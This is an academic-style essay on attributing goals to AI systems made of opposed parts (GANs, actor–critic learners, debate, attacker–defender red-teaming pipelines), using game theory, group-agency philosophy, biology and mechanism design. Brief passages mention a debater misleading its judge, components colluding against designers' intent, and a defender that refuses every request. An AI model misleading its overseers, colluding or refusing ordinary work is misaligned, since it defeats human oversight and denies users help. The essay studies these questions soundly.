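# Attributing goals to AI systems built from opposed components

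## Four kinds of AI system built from opposed parts

Some AI systems consist of two or more parts that their designers train or instruct to pursue different or contrary aims. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images while another learns to tell them from real photographs. In a debate, two language models argue for rival answers in front of a judge. A component is a part with its own aim, and its objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers for it (called a loss when lower is better). Components are opposed when success for one is wholly or partly failure for another. Designers build such systems because the contest can produce a result that is not in any component's objective, but this also makes it hard to say what goal, if any, the whole system has.

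The children's rule "I cut, you choose" has the same structure. A parent who wants two children to share a cake fairly has one cut it and the other pick a piece. Suppose the cake is uniform and the children care only about size. If the cutter makes pieces of 60 and 40 per cent, the chooser takes the 60 and the cutter gets 40. The cutter always ends up with the smaller piece, so a greedy cutter makes that piece as large as possible by cutting down the middle. Neither child wants fairness, and in the version the economist Maskin (2018) told in *Eric Maskin Honorary Degree Speech at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid*, the children "couldn't care less about the mother's goal".

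This example introduces most of the game theory terms that the subject needs. Each child's objective is the size of their own piece. The pieces always add up to the whole cake, so one child's gain is exactly the other's loss. If shares are measured from the halfway mark, 60 percent becomes +10 and 40 percent becomes −10. The payoffs then always add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. Taking the larger piece is the chooser's best response, the choice that serves a player best given what the others do. The cutter commits first and expects that response, so the even cut is the leader–follower equilibrium (economists also call it a Stackelberg equilibrium). It is also the intended equilibrium, the one at which the designer expects the contest to yield what the designer wants, because the parent set the rule to get an even split.

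Maskin (2019), in *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation*, explains that the parent needs the rule because children see cakes differently from adults, and the parent does not know which division each child would accept. If everyone saw the cake alike, the parent could simply cut it. When the children's tastes differ from each other, the equilibrium cut moves. Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, define the payoff of the leader (the cutter) by a cut at the chooser's midpoint, where the chooser values both sides equally. Suppose the cutter cares only about size, but the chooser loves a cherry near the right-hand end, so the last 30 per cent of the cake is worth as much to him as all the rest. A cutter who knows this cuts slightly to the left of that point. The chooser takes the piece with the cherry,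 which is worth just over half the cake to him, and the cutter gets a piece worth nearly 70 per cent to her.

This division is fair by Maskin's standard, since each child gets at least half by their own valuation, but it fails the standard that Brânzei and colleagues call equitability, which requires the two children to be equally happy. The payoffs now add up to about 120, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the children are only partly opposed. An observer could watch every cut and choice without learning which kind of fairness the parent had in mind.

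In many contests nobody moves first. The standard small case is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin at the same moment. Call them Even, who wins if the coins match, and Odd, who wins if they differ. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, gives these payoffs, with Even's listed first:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
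| Even shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium here, because Odd would gain by switching if the coins match, and Even would if they differ. But the players can also randomise. If Odd shows heads with probability *q*, Even earns on average *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. Unless *q* is one half, one of these is higher, and Even should play that side every time, which Odd could then exploit. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomise 50:50, with an average payoff of zero each.

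At that equilibrium Even is indifferent, since always showing heads would also earn zero on average as long as Odd kept randomising. The 50:50 mix is stable because an opponent could punish any lean towards heads or tails, not because Even's payoffs favour the mix for its own sake. So seeing two players toss fair coins doesn't show that either has fair coin-tossing as a goal.

Some games are simpler because a player has a dominant strategy, a choice that serves that player best whatever the others do. In Nachbar's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 6 instead of 4 against a player who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one who defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a similar military example, in which each soldier reasons that he should run, and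 the army collapses although every soldier would have preferred that all stand and fight. An outcome that no player intended can be one that a designer was relying on, as with the cake, or one that nobody wanted.

### What goes in, what comes out, and how opposed the parts are

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generator–discriminator pair. The inputs are a collection of real examples, such as photographs, and a stream of random numbers, which the generator turns into images. The discriminator takes an image, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it came from the collection. Training pushes the discriminator towards correct labels and the generator towards images that the discriminator gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. At the intended equilibrium,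 the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. The result is a generator that can produce new images. The two objectives are exact opposites in theory, but early in training the discriminator rejects the generator's poor images so confidently that the generator gets almost no training signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest a different generator objective with the same equilibrium and a stronger signal. The game is then no longer strictly zero-sum, though the two networks remain opposed. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) makes it zero-sum again by changing the discriminator's payoff to match.

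An actor–critic learner belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards. Its inputs are the state of an environment and the rewards, and its output is a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. The actor takes the state and outputs an action; the critic takes both and forecasts future reward. Training pushes the critic's forecasts towards the rewards that actually arrive, and the actor towards actions with high forecasts. These objectives differ but don't conflict, because an accurate critic is no worse off when the actor gets more reward. Pfau and Vinyals (2016) make this point in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, then describe an unusual environment in which the two become adversarial. The environment randomly shows either a real image or the actor's image, and gives a reward only for the real one. The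 actor cannot affect that reward, so it can only copy the features the critic currently associates with reward, and the critic soon learns to lower its forecasts for those features. With some adjustments, this is a generative adversarial network. Whether an actor and a critic are opposed therefore depends partly on their environment and can't be determined from their loss functions alone.

In a debate system, two debaters, often copies of a single language model, take turns defending rival answers to a question. A judge, which may be a person, a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) or a fixed rule, then scores the exchange. The system outputs the winning answer and, during training, a score for each debater. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues (2018) among the safety schemes that are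 implicitly multi-agent. If exactly one debater can win, the debaters' objectives are fully opposed. The judge is not opposed to either debater, however, and truth affects the score only through the judge's verdict. The designer hopes that the true answer is easier to defend, but an argument that sways the judge earns the same reward whether or not it is sound.

An attacker–defender pipeline starts with a model that its makers want to harden, called the defender, and a description of what the defender must never produce. The attacker, commonly another language model, writes prompts meant to elicit that content. A judge marks each reply as safe or harmful, and the makers train the defender on the attacks that succeeded. The pipeline produces a more robust defender and, as a by-product, a set of working attacks. On the judge's marks alone, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. But a defender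 with no other objective could win every round by refusing every request, so makers usually reward it for useful answers as well. The attacker gains nothing by making ordinary answers worse, so the two are only partly opposed. In some pipelines, the makers freeze the defender while the attacker searches for weaknesses. This is hardly a contest, because only the attacker adapts, and it amounts to ordinary optimisation against a fixed target.

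Players in a two-player zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating, because no outcome is better than another for both of them. Components that are only partly opposed may gain by cooperating, even where the designers wanted them to compete. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion and list it as one of three basic ways in which multi-agent systems fail.

### The system in training and the product

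The opposed parts often compete only during training. Goodfellow and colleagues draw samples from a trained generator by running it without the discriminator. Likewise, an actor can control a robot without a critic, and a company can release a hardened defender without releasing the attacker. With debate, the contest may continue in the finished product, where two debaters and a judge run on every question users ask, or a designer may use debate only to train a model that later answers alone.

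Anyone making a claim about "the system" has to specify whether they mean the generator–discriminator pair in training or the deployed generator. The pair has two opposed objectives and weights that change at every training step. The deployed generator has fixed weights, no opponent, and no loss being computed for it. Even if the pair had a goal, we would need a further argument to conclude that the generator inherited it.

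### Four things that "the system's goal" may mean

People who discuss the goal of an AI system built from opposed parts may mean any of four things, and they can easily switch between them without noticing.

One is a component's objective. This is usually the clearest of the four because the designer wrote it down, such as getting more cake, labeling correctly, or winning in front of the judge. But it is the goal of only one part, which leaves open what the whole system's goal is. Adding the objectives together does not help in a strict zero-sum game, because the sum is always zero.

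Another is the outcome the contest tends towards, such as the even split or the match between generated and real images. This outcome belongs to the whole, but the rules alone do not determine it. Brânzei and colleagues study children who repeatedly divide an identical cake, with the chooser seeing each cut before picking. If the chooser always takes his favourite piece, the cutter can find his midpoint by binary search, narrowing the range with each cake. Over *T* cakes, she then gets nearly the full leader's payoff in all but about log *T* of them. A more strategic chooser can hold her to roughly half on average, while getting roughly half himself. The tastes and the rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the chooser plays. Saying where a contest tends therefore requires an assumption about how its players learn, and some contests never settle.

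A third candidate is the disposition of the part that remains after training. Suppose a child has cut five hundred cakes exactly in half under the rule that someone else chooses first. If she then shares a cake with a guest who will accept any piece, she may cut it evenly out of habit, or she may keep most of it because she wanted cake all along. Her record under the rule fits both predictions equally well. Only cuts made without a chooser could distinguish them, and a deployed component very often operates without the part that opposed it in training.

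Finally, the designer has a purpose. The parent wants fairness, and someone who sets up a debate wants a true answer. This purpose explains why the contest exists, but it need not appear in any component. If the parent had never cared about fairness and only wanted the children to stop shouting, the children would still have cut and chosen in the same way.

When a contest works as planned, the outcome matches the designer's purpose and the part that survives training behaves accordingly, so there is little reason to distinguish these four meanings. When something goes wrong, the meanings diverge, and three questions need separate answers. The first is whether a system of opposed components has a goal of its own, beyond the objectives of its parts. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could develop goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual", but we need some criterion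 to distinguish a group with a goal from a group whose members merely affect one another. The second is whether the system's goal, if it has one, is the equilibrium that the designer intended. The third is what anyone can say about the resulting system's goal if training stops before reaching an equilibrium, or cycles without ever reaching one.

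## What a group of conflicting parts must do to have a goal

People routinely say that firms, courts and states want things, and philosophers have asked when such statements are literally true. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its desires or goals), and a capacity to act on the two together. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. The definition also covers organisations and machines because it is functionalist. A state counts as a belief or a goal because of the role it plays, whether it is in a brain, a circuit or the minutes of a committee.

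List developed this account with the philosopher Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They also expect an agent's attitudes to fit the facts, to fit one another and to lead to action, though they allow that most agents make mistakes. Many groups achieve something together without meeting these conditions. When workers strike, or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, List holds that the individuals are the agents, not the group. But he still calls a group an agent when its members are locked in "deep and ongoing conflicts and power struggles", as long as observers need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

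The two children who cut and choose are closer to the strikers. The cutter has beliefs about what the chooser will take, and both children want cake, but no state of the pair plays the role of wanting an even split. The generator–discriminator pair is a harder case. The discriminator's weights encode differences between real and generated images, and its output steers the generator towards removing them. A functionalist could call that a goal of the pair. But the discriminator is trained to keep finding differences, so the weights that steer the pair towards a match also serve an objective that a perfect match would make impossible to achieve.

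### How a group can accept what its members reject

It is tempting to settle such cases by pointing out that no component wants the intended outcome. List and Pettit's best-known example, the discursive dilemma, shows why that is too quick. Suppose three school trustees have agreed to hire a candidate if, and only if, she can teach both maths and physics. They vote as follows:

| | Can she teach maths? | Can she teach physics? | Hire her? |
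|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each trustee is consistent, but by majority vote the board finds that the candidate meets each of the two requirements and also refuses to hire her. The board needs a procedure to restore consistency. It can vote on the two requirements and derive the decision from the results (the premise-based procedure), and hire her although two of the three trustees are against it. Or it can vote only on hiring (the conclusion-based procedure) and turn her down, but then it has no view on which subject she can't teach. The same three sets of opinions lead to opposite decisions, depending on the procedure.

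A group can even adopt a conclusion that all of its members reject. Suppose the board lets a maths specialist decide about maths and a physics specialist decide about physics, and each thinks the candidate can teach only the specialist's own subject. Both specialists would vote against hiring her, but the board combines their two yeses and hires her. Moen describes a case with this structure in *Redundant Group Agency*.

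A debate system may therefore aim at truth even though neither debater does, but the board example doesn't show that it has this aim. The board has a view about hiring because the trustees follow a procedure and then act on its result. In a debate system, the judge would have to fill that role, and in a generator–discriminator pair, the training rule would.

Moen's objection to List and Pettit starts from the fact that members can manipulate such procedures. Ben wants to keep the candidate out. Under the premise-based procedure, he can vote no on maths, against his own belief, and flip the majority on maths. Cleo can do the same on physics. If both do this, the board concludes that the candidate can teach neither subject, although two of the three trustees believe she can teach maths and two believe she can teach physics. An outsider would have expected this result if they had treated the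 three trustees as agents, but not if they had treated the board as a single rational agent.

In Moen's example, every member of a political party believes that greenhouse gases cause warming, but the party votes to deny it because most members oppose the policy that might follow from accepting it. He concludes that treating a group as an agent is reliable only under ideal conditions.

List and Pettit saw this danger and want group procedures to be incentive compatible, meaning that honest voting serves each member at least as well as misreporting. They show that a procedure has this property if it treats each proposition independently and if extra support for a proposition can never turn the group against it. But independence is hard to secure when propositions are linked, as the trustees' three questions are. As a fallback, they suggest persuading members to care more about getting the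 reasons right and less about the outcome, which they admit is difficult.

Opposed components make Moen's problem harder in one respect and easier in another. Training rewards a debater for misreporting whenever the judge fails to notice, so strategic behaviour is a standing feature of the system. But a designer can change a debater's objective through fairly ordinary engineering, whereas changing what the members of a parliament care about is an idealisation.

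### What would count as evidence

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit distinguishes two kinds of evidence for agency, a system's interaction with its impersonal environment and its interaction with people. He argues that in practice only the second kind can establish that a group is an agent, and that the groups we recognise as agents can make contracts and commitments. Pettit (2023) separates five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, acquiescence by the members, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

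The school board meets this standard well. It can offer the candidate the job in writing, and she can hold the board to the offer. Nobody can make an agreement with a generator and a discriminator. Two debaters and a judge produce a single answer, which is something like a voice. But a user who asks the same question the next day may get the opposite answer, and a basic debate system has no way to detect the contradiction. Adding a record of past verdicts and requiring new ones to be consistent with them would bring the system closer to Pettit's group agents without making the debaters any less opposed.

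Pettit's preference for interpersonal evidence may matter less for AI, because the impersonal evidence is much better than it is for human groups. An experimenter can reset an AI system and run it ten thousand times in altered environments to see what goal it pursues, whereas no one can rerun a firm's last financial year with different competitors.

In a 2021 paper, List extends the account to AI. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence in which the "hardware" is social instead of electronic. A debate system would then have electronic parts and a social organisation, and his definition allows such a system to be an agent. He also notes that the members of a group constitute it, whereas the designers of an AI system only cause it to exist. A designer's wish for true answers is therefore part of the debate system's history and is not by itself one of the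 system's goals. List adds that research on multi-agent systems has mostly studied how the agents interact and paid less attention to whether the whole becomes an agent.

### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defines having a goal in terms of how observers can predict a system. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his three ways of doing so. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate the voltages in its circuits but can often foresee its next move by assuming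 that it wants to win. For Dennett, a system that people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" has them. List disagrees on this last point, because he treats successful prediction as good evidence of agency but reserves the term for systems that meet his three conditions.

Under Dennett's test, a group of components counts as a collective agent if an observer can correctly predict its joint behaviour by treating it as one agent with one objective. The test is hard to apply to opposed components because, at the intended equilibrium, the group's supposed goal and the components' separate goals usually lead to the same prediction. When the cake is uniform, an observer who thinks the two children jointly want equal satisfaction expects a cut down the middle, and so does an observer who thinks each child is greedy.

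The two hypotheses predict different cuts for the cake with the cherry. A greedy cutter who knows the chooser's tastes cuts just short of the 70 per cent mark. If the pair's goal is equal satisfaction, and the chooser values the part without the cherry evenly along its length, the cut should fall at about 58 per cent. The cutter's piece is then worth 58 per cent of the cake to her. The chooser gets the cherry end, worth half the cake to him, plus a further 12 per cent of the cake's length, worth about 8 per cent, so his piece is also worth about 58 per cent to him. An observer who sees cuts near 70 per cent should reject the idea that the pair's goal is equal satisfaction.

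When we take the intentional stance toward a group, attributing a goal to it has content only if this leads to a prediction that a description of the parts would not. The evidence has to come from situations where the goal and the description of the parts lead to different predictions. Removing a component, changing the judge or altering the payoffs can create such situations, and causal tests of collective agency use these kinds of interventions systematically.

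The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's post, objected that a system's having been predictable as an agent in every case so far does not explain why it should remain so in new circumstances. Shah wants a further reason to expect this, such as an account of the system's mechanism or of what its training favours. jbkjr replied that one can demand a model that also works in unfamiliar situations, but agreed that finding one requires further assumptions about how the system works. They were discussing AI systems in general, but contests are especially exposed to this problem, for the same reason that a child's even cuts under the rule don't show how she would cut without a chooser.

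A group-level description can still be useful because it is short. Nobody can predict a large firm by modelling each of its employees, so "it wants to raise profits" is often the best available guide. Even when a system has only two components and the designer wrote down their objectives, someone who knows both loss functions may still be unable to predict what two large neural networks will do. "This system returns true answers" may predict a debate system's output better than anything a person could work out from the debaters' objectives. That description would be useful even if it could not be used to predict when the system would stop returning true answers.

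### Unity of purpose

Biologists also treat organisms as agents, as when they say that a swallow flies south to reach warmer places. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that this way of thinking works only where there is unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits contribute to a single overall goal, usually survival and reproduction. If different parts evolved to serve incompatible ends, it would be unclear whose goal the biologist was describing.

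Gardner and Grafen (2009) found that group adaptation occurs only where conflict within the group is absent or suppressed. Gardner (2019) restates this result in terms of selection in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a critical review of Okasha's book. Biologists can regard a social group as an agent that maximises its fitness only if natural selection within the group is absent or negligible, as it is in a group of clones.

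Suppose several unrelated insects share a nest, and a female who lays an extra egg gains one surviving offspring while the others together lose three. Selection within the nest favours laying the egg, although the nest as a whole would produce more offspring without it. A biologist who assumes that the nest maximises its offspring will predict no extra eggs and will probably be wrong. Now suppose the other females eat any extra egg they find. A female then gains nothing by laying one, and the biologist's prediction becomes correct.

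Training resembles selection within the nest, because each update pushes a component towards its own objective, if necessary at the other's expense. In a zero-sum game the total payoff never changes, so the components cannot raise it by showing restraint. A developer who trains ten generator–discriminator pairs and keeps the one with the best images adds something like selection between groups, but the networks within each pair are still trained against each other. The comparison is loose, since a result about natural selection in populations does not automatically hold for two neural networks, but it suggests that opposed components are especially unlikely to have a single goal as a group.

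Gardner separates having a goal from achieving it. A biologist who says that a trait has an optimum must have in mind some agent whose goal the trait could serve, but need not believe that the trait has reached that optimum. Biologists make good predictions from equilibrium models while accepting that no real population is ever truly at equilibrium. Similarly, a group of components might still have a goal even if the contest between them stops early or fails to settle. But an observer would first need a reason to treat the components as one agent, and equilibrium alone does not provide one.

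An older view in biology more readily allows a system with opposed parts to have a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes a dispute between the philosopher Ernest Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr. Nagel held that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. It must be able to reach the same end from different starting points (plasticity) and compensate for disturbances along the way (persistence). His example is the body's regulation of the water content of blood, which stays near 90 per cent. He added a requirement to exclude cases like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, where a simple physical law explains the result.

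Opposition can supply this kind of correction. If the children divide a uniform cake every day, a careless cut leaves the cutter with less cake, so she has a reason to cut more evenly tomorrow. On Nagel's view, the pair looks goal-directed for as long as such corrections work. Mayr would object that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise. He thinks the process also needs a program that encodes the goal, and neither child has a program for fairness. Okasha doubts the assumption Nagel and Mayr share, that goal-directedness is an objective natural kind that people discover rather than project onto nature.

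### When conflict serves a common end

Useful systems often contain opposed parts, and such parts can still meet Gardner's unity condition. The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it, and a person needs both to place a cup gently on a table. These muscles oppose each other only in the forces they exert. Their cells share one genome, one nervous system controls both, and neither muscle does better when the other wastes away.

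*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. In a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, the reviewer may reject everything the executor writes. Yet none of the three has an objective it could pursue against the system's purpose, so the paper treats the whole system as the smallest unit that acts independently. An agent that maximises its own profit in a market is different, because it can ignore or undermine what the market's operators want.

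By this distinction, debaters trained to win resemble a market, since a debater can pursue victory at the expense of truth. But Lee and colleagues call a group of agents a society only if its population is large, and two debaters are far too few. A debate system is therefore not a society, but it also lacks the feature that makes the coding system a single unit.

A parliament with an official opposition is a better objection, because its members do want different things. The opposition gains when the government loses a vote. Even so, the parliament passes one budget, other states can sign treaties with the country and expect it to keep them, and the losing side usually obeys laws that it voted against. This conflict is limited because a procedure turns the dispute into a single decision and the parties gain little by breaking that procedure, much as the insects gain nothing by laying eggs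 that their nestmates will eat. Gardner's condition requires that conflict within the group be suppressed, and a working constitution suppresses some kinds of conflict and allows others.

The objection is therefore partly right. Parts with contrary objectives can form a group that makes decisions and commits itself to them, provided that the rules prevent the more destructive ways of winning. Whether such a group has a stable goal is less certain. If one government starts a railway and the next cancels it, the parliament has made two valid decisions, but an observer who attributed a single transport policy to it would have predicted one of them wrongly. In an AI contest, much depends on whether the rules prevent wins that defeat the designer's purpose. For example, a debater can follow every rule and win with an argument that reliably misleads the judge, which the designer wanted to prevent.

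### Where the criteria disagree

Suppose a debate system in which exactly one debater can win has returned true answers to a thousand questions. Dennett's test favours attributing the goal of truth to it, at least until the observer finds questions on which falsehoods are easier to defend. List would count the answers as evidence, but would also require the system to have a state that functions as a desire for truth. Pettit would ask whether the system could stand by its answers when someone relied on them. Gardner's condition counts against attributing the goal, however good the answers are, because each debater gains only when the other loses.

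Gardner and Moen also disagree about how much a group-level goal must add to a description of the members. Gardner points out that in a clonal group the interests of the individual and the group coincide exactly. A biologist can describe a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium as pursuing its own evolutionary interest or as part of the whole body's response. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, and Gardner accepts both as valid. Moen accepts the group-level description only if it explains or predicts better than a description of the members. By his standard, attributing agency to the group could be redundant when its members are in perfect harmony, and is misleading when they seriously conflict. Gardner's position seems more useful for AI systems, because when the components' interests coincide, an observer has a reason to expect the group-level prediction to hold in new situations.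 Shah found that the intentional stance lacks a reason of this kind.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that all of this lacks adequate mathematics. He wants a theory that does for agents composed of other agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. It should describe the whole and the parts as the same type of object, represent their goals and beliefs, and express conflicts between levels, including cases in which the whole gains agency at its members' expense. Existing tools don't provide this. A Nash equilibrium, for instance, is a list of choices, not an agent. Kulveit sees some promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action in terms of beliefs. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what turns a collection of agents into a larger agent, and in practice he falls back on Dennett's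 stances.

A review published with Kulveit's piece sketches a toy model in which a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences over outcomes would make it the single best choice. The reviewer applies the same test to a group by treating the members' joint choice as one decision. In matching pennies, suppose both players toss their coins. If Even believes that Odd will anticipate any definite choice but can't anticipate a toss, then choosing heads or tails loses 1, while tossing earns 0 on average. Tossing is Even's single best choice, and the same holds for Odd, so each player's decision shows intent.

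The pair's joint decision does not. When both toss, the four possible results (two heads, two tails, and the two mixed results) are equally likely. If *u* measures how much the pair values each result, the value of tossing is the average:

¼[*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)]

Whatever the pair's preferences, tossing both coins can't be its single best choice. The value of tossing them is an average over the possible combinations of definite choices, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one of those combinations is always at least as good.

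The reviewer calls the model "extremely simplistic", and it has clear limits. Two strangers in different cities who each happen to show heads would pass its test for collective intent, because a pair that valued two heads most would choose the same result. The model also covers only preferences over results, so it can't express preferences about probabilities. For example, a casino that used the two players as a source of random numbers would prefer both players tossing their coins to any definite choice of heads or tails.

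## How a designer's aim is built into a contest

A parent can get two greedy children to split a cake evenly by having one cut it and the other choose a piece first. In implementation theory, economists study when this is possible in general. They start from the outcome that someone wants and ask whether any game would lead self-interested players to it. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) describes the wider field as the "engineering" side of economics, whereas most economists start from existing institutions and try to predict their results.

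The theory has four parts. The state of the world is whatever the players know and the designer doesn't. A social choice rule lists the outcome the designer wants in each state. The mechanism is the game, which consists of the choices open to each player and the outcome of each combination of choices. An equilibrium concept, such as Nash equilibrium, predicts how the players will behave. A mechanism implements the rule if, in every state, the predicted outcomes are the ones the designer wants.

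In Maskin's example, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares mainly about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings of the fuels depend on how much weight they give the future, which is little in state 1 and a lot in state 2. Both know the state, but the authority doesn't.

| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
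| First choice | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second choice | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third choice | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Last choice | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. It could ask them which state they are in, supply the matching fuel if they agree and toss a coin if they don't. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always reports state 1. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

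Maskin's solution is to have Alice choose a row and Bob a column, at the same moment:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | oil | coal |
| Alice: bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, left is a dominant strategy for Bob, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so her best response is top, and they get oil. In state 2, bottom is dominant for Alice, Bob's best response is right, and they get gas. The authority gets the fuel it wants in both states without learning the state, even though neither Alice nor Bob cares what it wants.

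The authority's aim is built into the fit between the rules and the particular players' objectives, so the table alone doesn't contain it. Suppose Alice and Bob swap roles, so that Bob picks the row and Alice the column. In state 1, if they start at oil, Bob switches to get nuclear power, Alice switches to get gas, Bob switches to get coal, and Alice switches back to oil. The cycle runs the other way in state 2, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium in either state.

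### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

Suppose the authority goes back to asking for the state, but cuts off both households if their answers differ. In state 1, two truthful answers are an equilibrium, since either household would cause a blackout by changing its answer alone. But two false answers are also an equilibrium, and they produce gas, Bob's last choice. Economists call this partial implementation, which means that at least one equilibrium in each state is good. Under full implementation, every equilibrium is good. *Eric Maskin, Nobel Laureate* (2007), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, calls the search for mechanisms that achieve full implementation the "implementation problem".

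In this case the authority can get full implementation by making the penalty milder. A blackout is so bad that it deters Alice and Bob from breaking a false agreement as well as a true one. If the authority instead supplies coal whenever their answers differ, two false answers in state 1 are no longer stable, because Bob prefers coal to gas and will change his answer. In state 2, Alice prefers coal to oil and will change hers.

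A designer with only a partial guarantee needs another reason to expect the players to reach the good equilibrium. This matters for AI systems because what their components learn can depend on where training starts. For example, a proof that honest answers are an equilibrium of a debate does not rule out a second equilibrium in which both debaters mislead the judge.

Some aims are impossible for any game to fully implement. Suppose Bob ranks the fuels as nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both states. Alice ranks them as gas, oil, coal, nuclear in state 1, and in state 2 she swaps only the last two. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Take any game with an equilibrium that gives oil in state 1, and suppose the players make the same choices in state 2. Bob has no reason to change his choice, because his ranking is the same. Alice would change hers only to get gas, the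 one fuel she prefers to oil in both states. But if changing her choice could get her gas, she would have changed it in state 1 too. Oil is therefore still an equilibrium outcome in state 2, where the authority wants nuclear power.

This aim violates a condition that Maskin calls monotonicity. The condition requires that if an outcome is wanted in one state, and no player ranks it lower relative to any alternative in a second state, it must also be wanted in the second state. Maskin proved that every fully implementable rule satisfies this condition. A threatened blackout would still give the authority a partial guarantee, but the bad equilibrium would remain alongside the good one.

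The result suggests a limit on what contests between AI components can achieve. A debater trained to win has the same preferences whichever answer is true, so truth can affect the equilibrium only by changing what the debaters can show the judge.

Maskin also found that monotonicity is sufficient when there are three or more players, provided that no single player can veto an outcome that all the others rank first. The two-player case is harder because a mechanism punishes anyone who departs from the equilibrium, and with only two players it may be impossible to tell which of them departed. A judge faces the same difficulty when two debaters accuse each other of lying.

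### What the players need to know

Equilibrium guarantees also differ in how much they require of the players, and those that rely on dominant strategies require the least. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem* notes that each player's dominant strategy is to bid her true valuation. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. If she bids 120 and the best rival bid is 110, she wins and loses 10. If she bids 80 and the best rival bid is 90, she misses a gain of 10. Bidding above or below her valuation never helps her, so she doesn't need to know what her rivals want or whether they understand the rules.

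A Nash equilibrium requires more. In state 1 of the energy game, Bob can go left without thinking about Alice, but her best move depends on his. She should play top if he goes left, but if he goes right by mistake, she should play bottom and get gas. So she has to know Bob's ranking and trust him to act on it. In a leader–follower equilibrium, only the leader has to know the other player's ranking and trust them to act on it. For example, a cutter has to know where the chooser's midpoint is, but the chooser just picks a piece.

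Whether a component has a dominant strategy affects what it learns in training, even if the components do not reason about each other at all. If it has one, feedback favours that strategy against every opponent, including a weak or changing one. Otherwise, the component may learn from feedback a reply that stops being good once its opponent improves.

### The judgment of Solomon

A well-known contest designed to reveal a hidden fact appears in the First Book of Kings. As The Conversation's *Vital Signs* retells it, two women came before King Solomon with two babies, one dead and one alive, and each claimed the living boy. Solomon ordered his men to cut the boy in two and give half to each woman. One woman begged him to spare the boy and give him to her rival. The other told him to go ahead, so that neither would have the child. Solomon gave the boy to the woman who had begged.

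In implementation theory, the state here is which woman is the mother. Both women know it and Solomon doesn't, and he wants the mother to have her child. His rule was to give the child to the woman who offered to give him up. An impostor who wants the child and foresees this rule should make the same offer. If she calls for the sword, she is certain to lose, but if both women offer to give the child up, Solomon can't tell which of them is the mother. *Solving King Solomon's Dilemma* (2009), a post on an economics blog, points out that a cleverer woman would have copied the true mother. It also says the method probably wouldn't have worked a second time, since later claimants could learn from the first case.

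Some economists have found more sense in the false mother's answer. *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem* treats the dispute as a case of one-sided malice. A woman who mainly wanted to deprive her rival could rationally have called for the sword. EconPort's teaching module *Why is King Solomon considered to have possessed divine wisdom* places the story among games with dominant strategies. But these readings fit the game Solomon announced better than the one he was playing. Under his real rule, calling for the sword gave the child to her rival, which is the worst result even for a malicious impostor. Solomon got the outcome he wanted because she made a mistake, and his procedure would have failed against a better player.

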